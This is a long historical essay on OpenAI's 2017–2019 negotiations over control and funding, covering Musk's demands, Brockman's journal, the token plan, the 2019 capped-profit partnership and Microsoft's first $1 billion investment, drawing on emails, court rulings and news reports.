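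Eight days later Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He expected the Chinese to do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and wrote that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. In his reply, which OpenAI published in 2024, he proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project, at a date he gave as "??". Someone whose main aim was to get rich would probably not have planned for the last stage, because investors are unlikely to pay much for a company they expect a government to take over.

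On 11 August, a few hours after OpenAI's bot won at Dota 2 in Seattle, Musk asked the other founders to meet or talk the next afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event." The published copy is partly blacked out, and Musk gives no reason in the legible part. OpenAI's needs had not changed that evening, but the win had impressed a large audience, which made it a good time to look for investors.

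### Zilis's notes of 28 August

Brockman and Sutskever discussed the plan with Zilis on the last weekend of August. Just after midnight she sent Musk her notes, arranged as seven unanswered questions. Five were about how much control Musk would have, how long he would keep it, and how much of his time OpenAI would get in return.

The two men were willing to tie Musk's control to how much he worked. They would not accept more control for less work, because they feared he would not have time to learn what he needed to make good decisions. They also wondered about letting everyone else overrule him if they unanimously disagreed with him. Their one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk could be in charge for the first two or three years, but after that power had to be distributed, whatever had happened to the other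 founders.

The sixth question was how to divide the shares. Brockman's instinct was to split them equally. Zilis disagreed, but found him willing to listen. He pointed out that Sutskever had in some ways contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. They also worried that the company would set aside too few shares for employees.

Only the last question was about how much to raise. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a large first round because of the $100 million data centre. Zilis thought they would be satisfied with a round of $200 million to $1 billion, near-full control for Musk if he worked five to ten hours a week, and stakes for themselves of somewhat more than a tenth of his.

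Google appears in these notes only as the employer whose money Sutskever had turned down, and DeepMind does not appear. The founders may have thought the competition too obvious to mention. Still, six weeks after Sutskever compared OpenAI's hardware with Google's, most of the issues they had left to settle concerned Musk.

"This is very annoying," Musk replied seven minutes later. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." But he kept negotiating.

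### Musk's terms

On 4 September Brockman and Zilis exchanged texts about a proposal under which Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the total, whichever was greater. One of them wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the company. (OpenAI attributes this to Zilis, but it reads more like Brockman's answer to her questions.)

Musk asked for more seats in an email to Sutskever early on 13 September. Holders of common stock, the ordinary shares that founders and staff receive, would elect three directors: Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Investors in the first round would appoint four, and Musk would hold a large majority of that round. Musk wrote that he would so "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". As new investors and independent directors joined, the board would grow to 12, or more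 likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". His share of the votes would fall from four-sevenths to a third and then to a quarter, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with.

Musk wanted a rule that new directors could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block a newcomer, and Musk would appoint four. The same rule would apply to removing directors, so the other founders could not remove his appointees. His control would end only if his appointees kept voting to dilute it.

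He may have intended that. He wrote that he was "super tired", and that in his experience board decisions hardly ever came down to a single vote. But Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee, and these terms left them relying on his goodwill.

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, which the founders called a "B-corp". This type of company can pay profits to shareholders, but its directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

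Musk's later claim that he wanted OpenAI to stay charitable rests partly on Brockman's notes of a call that month. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge's ruling of January 2026, describes Musk as insisting throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". But a longer extract from the notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) shows Musk asking how to turn the nonprofit into something that was "essentially philanthropic" and was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". He thought it vital not to lose the moral high ground, and he would have kept the nonprofit alive in some form. Sutskever was less keen on keeping the charity and adding an ordinary company, because the company would not be bound by the mission. He preferred a new entity that would be bound by it. Musk agreed and said he was "pretty excited about doing this with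 you".

According to OpenAI, Musk said he wanted a majority because he needed and deserved it, wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and had suffered before from not having full control. When the founders discussed who would succeed him, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. These are his opponents' recollections, and they have varied. In 2024, OpenAI also reported Musk saying that he did not care about equity personally, but it left this out of its 2026 version.

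If the $80 billion figure is right, and Musk expected all of it to come from OpenAI, a 50–60% stake would have been worth that much once the company was valued at $133–160 billion. He was planning to make a private fortune, even if he meant to spend it on Mars.

### The letter of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts".

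They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had apparently assured them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI it would matter more than anyone in it, so he could carry on without them.

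Then they reminded him that they had all wanted OpenAI because they were afraid Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They told him it would therefore be a mistake to set up "a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when they could design one that avoided that possibility.

By 2017, two of the founders had noticed that the founders' 2015 argument against Google applied equally to anyone who won, including themselves. The two admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean because it had "seemed so hubristic".

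This letter is strong evidence that Brockman and Sutskever's fear of DeepMind did not override their other concerns. They believed that working with Musk gave them their best chance of success, and they said they would give up equity and let him fire them easily if necessary. If they had cared only about beating Hassabis, they would have signed. They also had a personal reason not to want Musk as an all-powerful boss, but they had already made the same objection to Zilis in August.

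They had a smaller worry about Cerebras, which they expected Musk to buy through Tesla. Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which was not part of OpenAI's mission.

Brockman and Sutskever also criticised Altman. They praised him for standing up to Musk but wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what a system is designed to minimise. They did not know why he cared so much about being chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?"

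Finally, they admitted their own failings. They had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and they had not pushed back on control because their equity seemed good enough. Money had therefore influenced the talks by making them more willing to accept Musk's terms. Nothing in the letter suggests that it made them want to build AGI faster.

Musk answered within ten minutes that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who gave them free money to create a start-up. He wrote again that afternoon to say that his earlier offer no longer stood.

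The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to keep the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave for something else. Altman planned to step away for ten days to decide how much he could trust them. By then almost all the staff had heard that there would be no for-profit company.

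Musk seems to have carried out his threat about funding, at least in part, though he kept paying OpenAI's rent. According to the ruling on FindLaw, he gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and his total of about $38 million includes $12.7 million for rent. The remaining $25 million or so equals only five quarterly gifts, so he cannot have given one every quarter for those two years.

### Brockman's notes

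Brockman had been keeping a journal since 2010. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, a Wall Street Journal article, that it runs to hundreds of pages and that Brockman typed it on his laptop, for himself, to work through decisions. He called the style "chain of thought". The entries are useful because he had no reason to impress anybody, but they may also include ideas he rejected soon after writing them down.

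In September 2017 he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". The ruling dates the entry only to September, so it is unclear whether he wrote it before or after his letter offering to give up his equity.

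He was right about the economics. Suppose Musk took 50–60% and Brockman got a tenth as much, or 5–6%. The company would have to be worth about $17–20 billion before his stake reached $1 billion. With the equal split he had wanted in August, and four founders, it would need to be worth only $4 billion. (Both figures ignore the shares that would go to employees and later investors.)

Greg Brockman said in pretrial questioning that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation, but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026).

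The other contested notes date from November, and OpenAI gives this account of the weeks before. In early October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and signing a non-solicit agreement. The two considered this but never agreed. A few weeks later Musk told them it was a happy accident that the planned company had fallen through, because it could never have raised enough money. He began urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

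On 6 November Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that he would like Musk to stay on the board, but that if they would not be happy in the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Sutskever somewhat preferred the b-corp but could live with the nonprofit. After breakfast with him, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He ranked a b-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do something of their own third, and they preferred all three to Tesla.

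He and Sutskever then met Musk and, according to his notes, said they wanted to get more results and raise money as a nonprofit. Musk replied that he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office, and that he had never expected to provide 70% of the cash himself. He said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that OpenAI wanted $10 billion. But he supported the attempt, and offered to take a lesser title if giving somebody else a grander one would bring them in.

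In the same entry, Brockman wrote the sentences that caused the most trouble in court. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added, about Musk, "The true answer is that we want him out." He could not imagine turning OpenAI into a for-profit without a "very nasty fight", in which Musk would correctly say that they had not been honest with him. He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

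Musk's lawyers treat these notes as a confession. One of them, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's leaders had given "knowingly false assurances" in favour of "their personal self-enrichment". OpenAI replied that Musk had picked out fragments. It said Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for committing to the nonprofit, and refused because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then form a company anyway.

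The context helps OpenAI against the accusation of lying. Brockman was telling himself not to make a promise he might break, which is roughly what an honest person would do. In September, he and Altman had also told Musk something weaker than the "firm commitment" Musk had demanded. Altman said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman said he would like to continue with it. Sam Brunson, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Roytburg (2026) in *Musk vs. Altman* that to show fraud, Musk would probably need an explicit promise that they would never create a for-profit subsidiary. Brunson doubted that such a promise existed.

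But people can mislead someone without promising anything. Brockman knew that Musk would feel deceived, and thought Musk would be right. OpenAI says that its preference for a company was no secret and that Musk and his staff knew of it. If so, it is odd that Brockman thought Musk would be right to accuse them of dishonesty.

The context helps OpenAI less on the question of money. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's rebuttal did not address the passage about $1 billion. Days after the November meeting, under the heading "our plan", Brockman also wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit". He may have meant billions for OpenAI, which needed them for hardware, but the September entry makes it plausible that he meant money for himself.

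These entries are the best evidence in the published documents that a founder wanted to get rich from OpenAI. They cannot explain why OpenAI was in a hurry in 2016, because the earliest entry that Cohen describes as weighing money against the mission dates from August 2017, when the founders were already dividing up shares. But the entries do make it hard to believe that Brockman favoured a company only because GPUs were expensive.

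Another line in the November entry also weakens the compute explanation. Drafting what to tell Musk, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI spent about a third of that in 2018. Brockman may have been trying to make the nonprofit sound workable to Musk. Even so, he seems to have thought that money would only become a problem in later years, when OpenAI would need the $10 billion. He also expected a "totally diff world" for fundraising once OpenAI had shown off the robot hand and a bot for five-player Dota.

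### The token plan

Over the winter the founders looked for a way to raise $10 billion without giving Musk control. They settled for a time on an initial coin offering, or ICO, in which an organisation sells newly created digital tokens to the public. Start-ups had raised large sums this way in 2017, often with little more than a description of the tokens' future use. In a note to Musk in March 2018, Zilis described OpenAI's version as something like an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". Buyers would apparently prepay for computing time, and OpenAI could spend their money on the hardware.

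Selling tokens would have suited OpenAI because the buyers would not have to become voting shareholders. OpenAI says the plan still involved a for-profit subsidiary, and that Musk agreed to it in mid-January and told the others they had solved their long-term funding problem. If so, he accepted a for-profit arm four months after telling them to remain a nonprofit. The published emails neither confirm this account nor rule it out. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the token sale and its unintended effects. He wanted to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day. Musk replied "Absolutely", which could mean that he supported the sale or only that he thought Altman should consult the staff.

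Ten days later Musk rejected the ICO. He wrote that it would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved, and that if something seems too good to be true, it is. Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view.

### Karpathy, Google and Tesla

Musk's rejection came in a longer message about Google. On 31 January Karpathy had sent him a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had submitted 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had each submitted between 20 and 30. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure, since some companies care less than others about publishing.

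Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded the chart to the other founders and drew a much stronger conclusion. OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", he wrote, and without "immediate and dramatic action" everyone but Google would become irrelevant. He saw two possible ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both. Expanding OpenAI would take far more donations and a stronger board. He was unhappy with how the others had managed things, and said he would become much more involved if they fixed the problems. Otherwise he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly.

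A count of conference papers cannot show that anyone is certain to fail. Google had many more researchers than OpenAI, so it would have submitted more papers even if the two were equally good. Brockman answered that OpenAI probably had the most accepted papers per submitter. But Musk had been predicting since 2016 that OpenAI would not catch up, so he would probably have reached the same conclusion without the chart.

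He asked Karpathy what to do. Karpathy's reply, late that night, is the fullest case anyone made for joining Tesla:

1. Work at the cutting edge of AI is expensive. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016 without counting compute, and was perhaps spending $500 million a year by 2018. Alphabet could easily afford this, since it had earned about $20 billion in 2016.
2. Reaching AGI will need a great deal of compute, and possibly little else. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and anyone could copy a published improvement almost at once.
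3. OpenAI was "burning cash", and its way of raising money could never reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google, an $800 billion company.
4. Turning OpenAI into a for-profit company would probably attract a lot of investment. But creating a product from scratch would take a long time and distract from research, and investors might push the company in the wrong direction.
5. Tesla already had a supply chain and cars with computers and internet connections. With OpenAI's help, it could have fully self-driving cars in two or three years, sell a great many of them, and use the revenue to pay for AI research.

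He concluded that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He thought Apple and Amazon would be too different in culture, and saw nothing else that might provide "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

Tesla was a strange choice of cash cow. In November Musk had boasted to Brockman and Sutskever that he could raise $1 billion for it in a week, then joked about its weak finances by asking, "have you seen that company's financials?" OpenAI would have depended on Musk's talent for raising capital, at least until the self-driving cars arrived, and they took far longer than three years. Tesla also had shareholders, so Karpathy's worry about pressure from investors applied to his own proposal. Karpathy was also advising Musk, his boss, to put OpenAI under the company that employed them both.

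He was also wrong about the alternative. OpenAI took outside investment in 2019, and by January 2023, five years after Karpathy said he could see no other way, Microsoft had agreed to invest a further $10 billion.

Karpathy's argument helps explain why OpenAI thought it needed so much money. He asked who else could match what Google could spend, rather than estimating what it would cost to build AGI. OpenAI would have counted as rich if it had compared itself with a good university instead.

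Brockman had replied to Musk an hour before Karpathy did. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but wanted to expand OpenAI itself, with custom hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people were willing to donate and had a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI was losing recruits, he added, but "pretty much only" over pay.

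In the same email, Brockman said that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit, and that Altman was working on a way to raise funds without a public offering. The two statements are compatible if a charity controls a company, which is the structure OpenAI ended up with. But they are in tension with what Brockman had written in November about wanting the B-corp. Musk had not seen what Brockman wrote then.

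Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote, "Andrej is exactly right." He called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google" and said its chance of becoming a counterweight was small but not zero.

According to OpenAI, Musk had offered it an immediate budget of $1 billion, growing exponentially after that, if it became part of Tesla, but its staff did not want to work there. It is unclear whether Tesla could have found the money. If the offer was genuine, the $1 billion would have covered about twenty years of spending at OpenAI's 2018 rate. The founders wanted more compute and to keep up with Google, but they turned the offer down because they were not willing to work for Musk.

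### Musk leaves

Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In late March, Zilis reminded him that he was technically still on the board and needed to send Altman a brief resignation backdated to 20 February.

OpenAI said publicly that Musk was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest as Tesla did more work on AI, and that he would continue to donate and advise. The conflict already existed. OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk had asked it to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and a colleague, Scott Gray, spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy. OpenAI's public explanation did not mention the five months of argument about who would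 run OpenAI and how it would be funded.

OpenAI has since given a less friendly account. In its 2024 reply to Musk's first lawsuit, it wrote that he had wanted either full control or a merger with Tesla, and that he left saying Google needed a relevant competitor. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's position was that Musk was lashing out after failing to make it part of Tesla.

In the court case, Musk's side blames his co-founders. The Republic, drawing on evidence submitted to the judge, reports that Musk began to suspect Altman and Brockman of plotting to turn the laboratory into a for-profit company, and that he cut ties even though Altman tried to reassure him.

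Suspicion could explain Musk's email of 20 September, in which he complained about giving free money to a start-up. It explains his January emails much less well. In those he complained about management, a weak board and Google, but he accused nobody of wanting to make money, and he proposed putting OpenAI inside a company with shareholders. By OpenAI's account, he also did not object when the others talked of raising billions.

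Control explains more, since Musk would have run both the company he proposed in September and the enlarged Tesla laboratory he proposed in January. But it does not explain why he stayed for five months after the founders refused his terms, or why he offered in November to give up titles if that would attract other donors.

Musk's despair about Google also seems to have been genuine. In December 2018, when he no longer had a board seat to bargain with, he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He may have left because he thought OpenAI would lose, but he had also convinced himself that it could win only if he ran it.

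## The capped-profit company of 2019

### From 50 times to 100

Within five weeks of Musk's farewell to the staff, Altman was working on a replacement for the token sale. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman was planning an investment for the "4-5 large corporates who are interested". Each could earn up to 50 times its investment if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI". The corporations apparently seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons".

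If Zilis was right, these investors mainly wanted to be close to the technology, so a limit on their profits would matter little to them. The limit also partly addressed a concern Brockman and Sutskever had raised the previous autumn, that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns didn't fit OpenAI's mission.

On 23 April Zilis reported that OpenAI would definitely sell "equity that has a fixed maximum return", through what she called a rather unique subsidiary. Altman wanted to start the first round within four to six weeks. He now expected most of the money to come from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and corporations were only a possibility.

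Microsoft's executives had heard about OpenAI's commercial plans by 7 March 2018, when Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that he wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" were aware of them. He couldn't imagine that the donors had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for-profit thing on its back". According to GeekWire, Scott testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Hoffman, a friend who sat on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, Scott had dinner with Altman and learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the nonprofit's board. Altman was raising $500 million and planned to leave Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time. Scott said he had never seen a capped-profit company before and found the idea "surprising and interesting".

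On 17 December Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". The charity ended that month with $18.9 million in cash, enough for little more than four months at its 2018 rate of spending, so Altman was presumably counting on the new investors.

Nine days later Musk sent Sutskever and Brockman the email in which he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0%. He compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which he considered hopelessly behind his own SpaceX and kept going by Bezos's ego. He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

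Altman had already been designing the capped-profit company for nine months by the time of this email, so the email cannot have prompted it. But Musk's remark that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough" may have referred to the $500 million round, if he knew about it. He wanted "billions per year immediately", and his only stated reason for needing so much was the comparison with Google.

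### The announcement and its draft

Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019. He explained that Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had led the first round, and that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". OpenAI (2019) published the final text on 11 March. It would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers, and "attracting and retaining talented people". The two versions explain this need differently:

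| Subject | Draft of 6 March | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI was growing | "exponential growth of compute investments in the field" | "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power" |
| How it described the choice | "we've needed to scale much faster" | "decided to scale much faster" |
| Donations | "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit" | No equivalent |
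| An ordinary company | Considered, but feared it would mean "giving up our mission" | No existing legal structure "strikes the right balance" |
| Income before AGI | Open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" | No equivalent |
| Later changes to the structure | No equivalent | "we may update our implementation as the world changes" |

In the draft, OpenAI had to grow because everyone else in the field was spending more. The published reason is scientific and would apply even to a laboratory with no rivals. So somebody at OpenAI removed the competitive reason from the opening paragraph, perhaps only to make it read better.

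Sutskever brought competition back into the explanation the same day. In a Reddit comment that TechCrunch quoted, he wrote that there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge" without a massive increase in spending on compute. He thought building AGI would need it too, but he mentioned the cutting edge first. To stay at the cutting edge, a laboratory has to match its best rivals, so the compute it needs depends partly on how much they buy.

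The missing sentence about donations is more awkward for OpenAI, because the simplest defence of the new structure is that OpenAI could not raise enough as a charity. TechCrunch had to infer that OpenAI was "essentially" admitting this. The draft's claim was true, since the charity had raised just under $50 million in its best year and OpenAI wanted billions. But the draft did not say how hard anyone had tried to raise donations. In January 2018 Brockman had found potential backers keener to invest than to donate, and within two months Altman was designing an arrangement for the investors. OpenAI's leaders may have worried that the sentence would invite questions about how hard they had tried, or embarrass their remaining donors.

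Altman made the argument publicly that October, telling a conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, Vanian (2019) noted that the charity United Way reported raising $4.6 billion a year. Altman's forecast was fairly good, since by 2024 OpenAI was spending about $7 billion a year on compute alone. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI, as a nonprofit, could have raised the few hundred million dollars it might have needed for 2019 and 2020.

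OpenAI wrote less about pay in the announcement, but its new policy was a clear change from 2015. It could now attract employees with "startup-like equity", a kind of reward that Altman had dropped from his plans in June 2015 to reduce conflicts of interest. This probably helped with hiring, as Brockman had complained in 2018 that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost people. The equity also gave staff, for the first time, a financial reason to want OpenAI to win.

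OpenAI has edited the published page since 2019, so some of its differences from the draft may be more recent. The page now lists Zilis among the directors "as of March 11, 2019", but the draft and TechCrunch's report from that day list Sue Yoon instead. The sentence about donations, however, was missing from the start, since TechCrunch quoted the passage where it would have been and the quotation doesn't include it.

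Musk wrote to Altman on the afternoon of the announcement, after seeing a Bloomberg headline that called Musk a co-founder. He wanted OpenAI to make clear that he held no stake in the new company. Altman answered, "on it". In 2022 Altman reminded Musk that he hadn't wanted the equity OpenAI offered him when it set up the company.

### How the partnership worked

A limited partnership has two kinds of partner. The general partner runs the business, while the limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits without managing anything. In OpenAI LP the general partner was the nonprofit, and the limited partners were the investors and employees. OpenAI described four main protections for its mission:

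1. The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
2. The company's primary fiduciary duty, meaning its legal duty to put somebody else's interests first, was to the aims of the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting this "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".
3. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. Decisions about payouts were one example.
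4. Each limited partner's return had a cap, agreed in advance. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.

Altman later told Musk that the structure also let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". If it did, investors were accepting an unusual risk, and this power would have been a stronger protection than the cap.

Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the company, which meant at most three of its eight members in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees. Hoffman was a fourth possible stakeholder, because the announcement listed his charitable foundation among the investors. OpenAI did not explain whether a foundation's stake counted as its founder's own.

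The voting rule made sense for payouts, where anyone could see the conflict, but it was less useful for decisions about speed. Suppose the directors had to choose between training a larger model that year and waiting for more safety work. Those with stakes could gain from going ahead, but they could call the choice an ordinary research decision and vote on it. The rule also did nothing to address a director with no stake who voted to go ahead out of fear of DeepMind.

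The cap limits each investor's return to a fixed multiple of the amount invested, and the nonprofit receives the rest. In the first round the multiple was 100, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake yielded $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. If it yielded $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

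### Whether the cap restrained anyone

Many people thought a hundredfold cap was hardly a cap. TechCrunch reported the complaint that OpenAI's profits were "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times would have served much the same purpose. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the AI researcher Irpan (2020) likened a hundredfold return to the reward for investing early in a very successful company. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a journal for charities, called the new company "chimerical" and said OpenAI had switched sectors "willy-nilly".

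OpenAI said in the announcement that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. It described the cap on investors' returns, set as a multiple of their investment, as "commensurate with the risks" and expected a lower cap for later investors.

The next table shows what the nonprofit would receive from a $10 million investment under three different caps:

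| Total yield of the stake | Cap of 10 times | Cap of 50 times | Cap of 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $900 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $99.9 billion | $99.5 billion | $99 billion |

The size of the cap matters a great deal if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, which is the case the critics had in mind. It hardly matters if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, which is the case OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable only if one takes its hopes for AGI seriously. Its leaders did, and so did Musk at times, though at other times he predicted that they would fail.

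The risk also partly explains the high cap. An investor who expects either to reach the cap or to lose everything breaks even on average with a 2% chance of success if the cap is 50 times the investment, and with a 1% chance if it is 100 times. Both figures would be higher if they accounted for the years of waiting. Altman's statement that investors should never expect a profit is consistent with a high cap if he meant that they would probably lose their money. But investors who thought of the money as a gift would not have needed a hundredfold return, and Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times with the corporations a year earlier. No published email explains the increase. Hoffman and Khosla may have asked for a higher cap because they had less use for access to the technology than the corporations did.

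The cap's main weakness as a restraint on racing was that it limited investors' gains without making them more patient. An investor who had doubled their money could still receive another 98 times their original investment, and would want it soon. The cap would have weakened that motive only after OpenAI had become extremely profitable, and by then the race might have been over.

The cap became relevant sooner than the critics expected. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the nonprofit's 26% stake in October 2025 at about $130 billion, which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion. If later investors had not diluted it, a stake bought in the first round at a valuation below $5 billion would by then have been worth more than 100 times its price. OpenAI had meanwhile lowered the cap for new investors, which Altman said in 2021 was a single-digit multiple, but by 2023 the company had reportedly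 changed its rules so that the cap would rise over time.

### Microsoft's billion

Microsoft did not invest in the first round. In July 2019 it committed $1 billion under separately negotiated terms, with an option to add a second billion. OpenAI had told Fortune (2019) that later investors would have different caps.

Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's leaders saw little value in OpenAI. In January 2018 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he couldn't tell "what research they are doing" or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, according to TechCentral. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", according to a court exhibit described by GeekWire. In August 2017 an executive in charge of Microsoft's cloud business had rejected OpenAI's request for cheap computing for Dota because Microsoft would lose too much money on it, and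 OpenAI went to Google instead. The rival that worried Microsoft's executives in January was Amazon, which might win OpenAI as a customer.

Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that US courts later made public in the government's antitrust case against Google. Much of it is blacked out. In the legible part of *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He "got very, very worried" when he investigated the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models.

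His main example was BERT, the language model that Google had released in October 2018. Microsoft had Google's design, but its computers were not up to the job, and it needed about six months to train its own copy of the larger, 340-million-parameter version. Google had BERT for at least six months before that, so by Scott's count it had gained a year to put the model into its products and start on bigger ones. He thought he could see the results. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's automatic completion of sentences was getting "scarily good". In his view, Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

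Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, the same day. He wrote that it explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. In a memo, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead, that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results, and that building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of computers to build, as Google's own laboratories did for Google.

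This is strong evidence that fear of Google helped persuade Microsoft. Scott wrote it privately, years before Musk sued, and included embarrassing details about his own company. He was trying to win approval for an expensive deal, so he had some reason to make the gap sound alarming, but Gates was a sceptical reader who knew Microsoft well. Nadella testified that Gates still wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Nadella said that he and Scott decided to invest because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was the most promising approach.

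The email exchange probably mattered less than Confino (2024) suggested in writing that it would ultimately "kick-start" Microsoft's investment in AI. Since at least December 2018, Altman had been working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, and in March he was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment, though he didn't name the investor to Musk. Nadella's reply also reads as if he had already made up his mind.

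On 14 July Hood wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", by which she presumably meant that Microsoft's maximum return exceeded what most listed companies were worth. She was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling it computing than from the investment, and the cap did not apply to those sales. Microsoft could therefore make money each time OpenAI trained a larger model, which gave it another reason to favour speed.

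In public, the two companies described the deal differently. Microsoft (2019) called it a partnership "founded on shared values of trustworthiness and empowerment". That may well have been sincere, but it doesn't show how worried Scott was about BERT.

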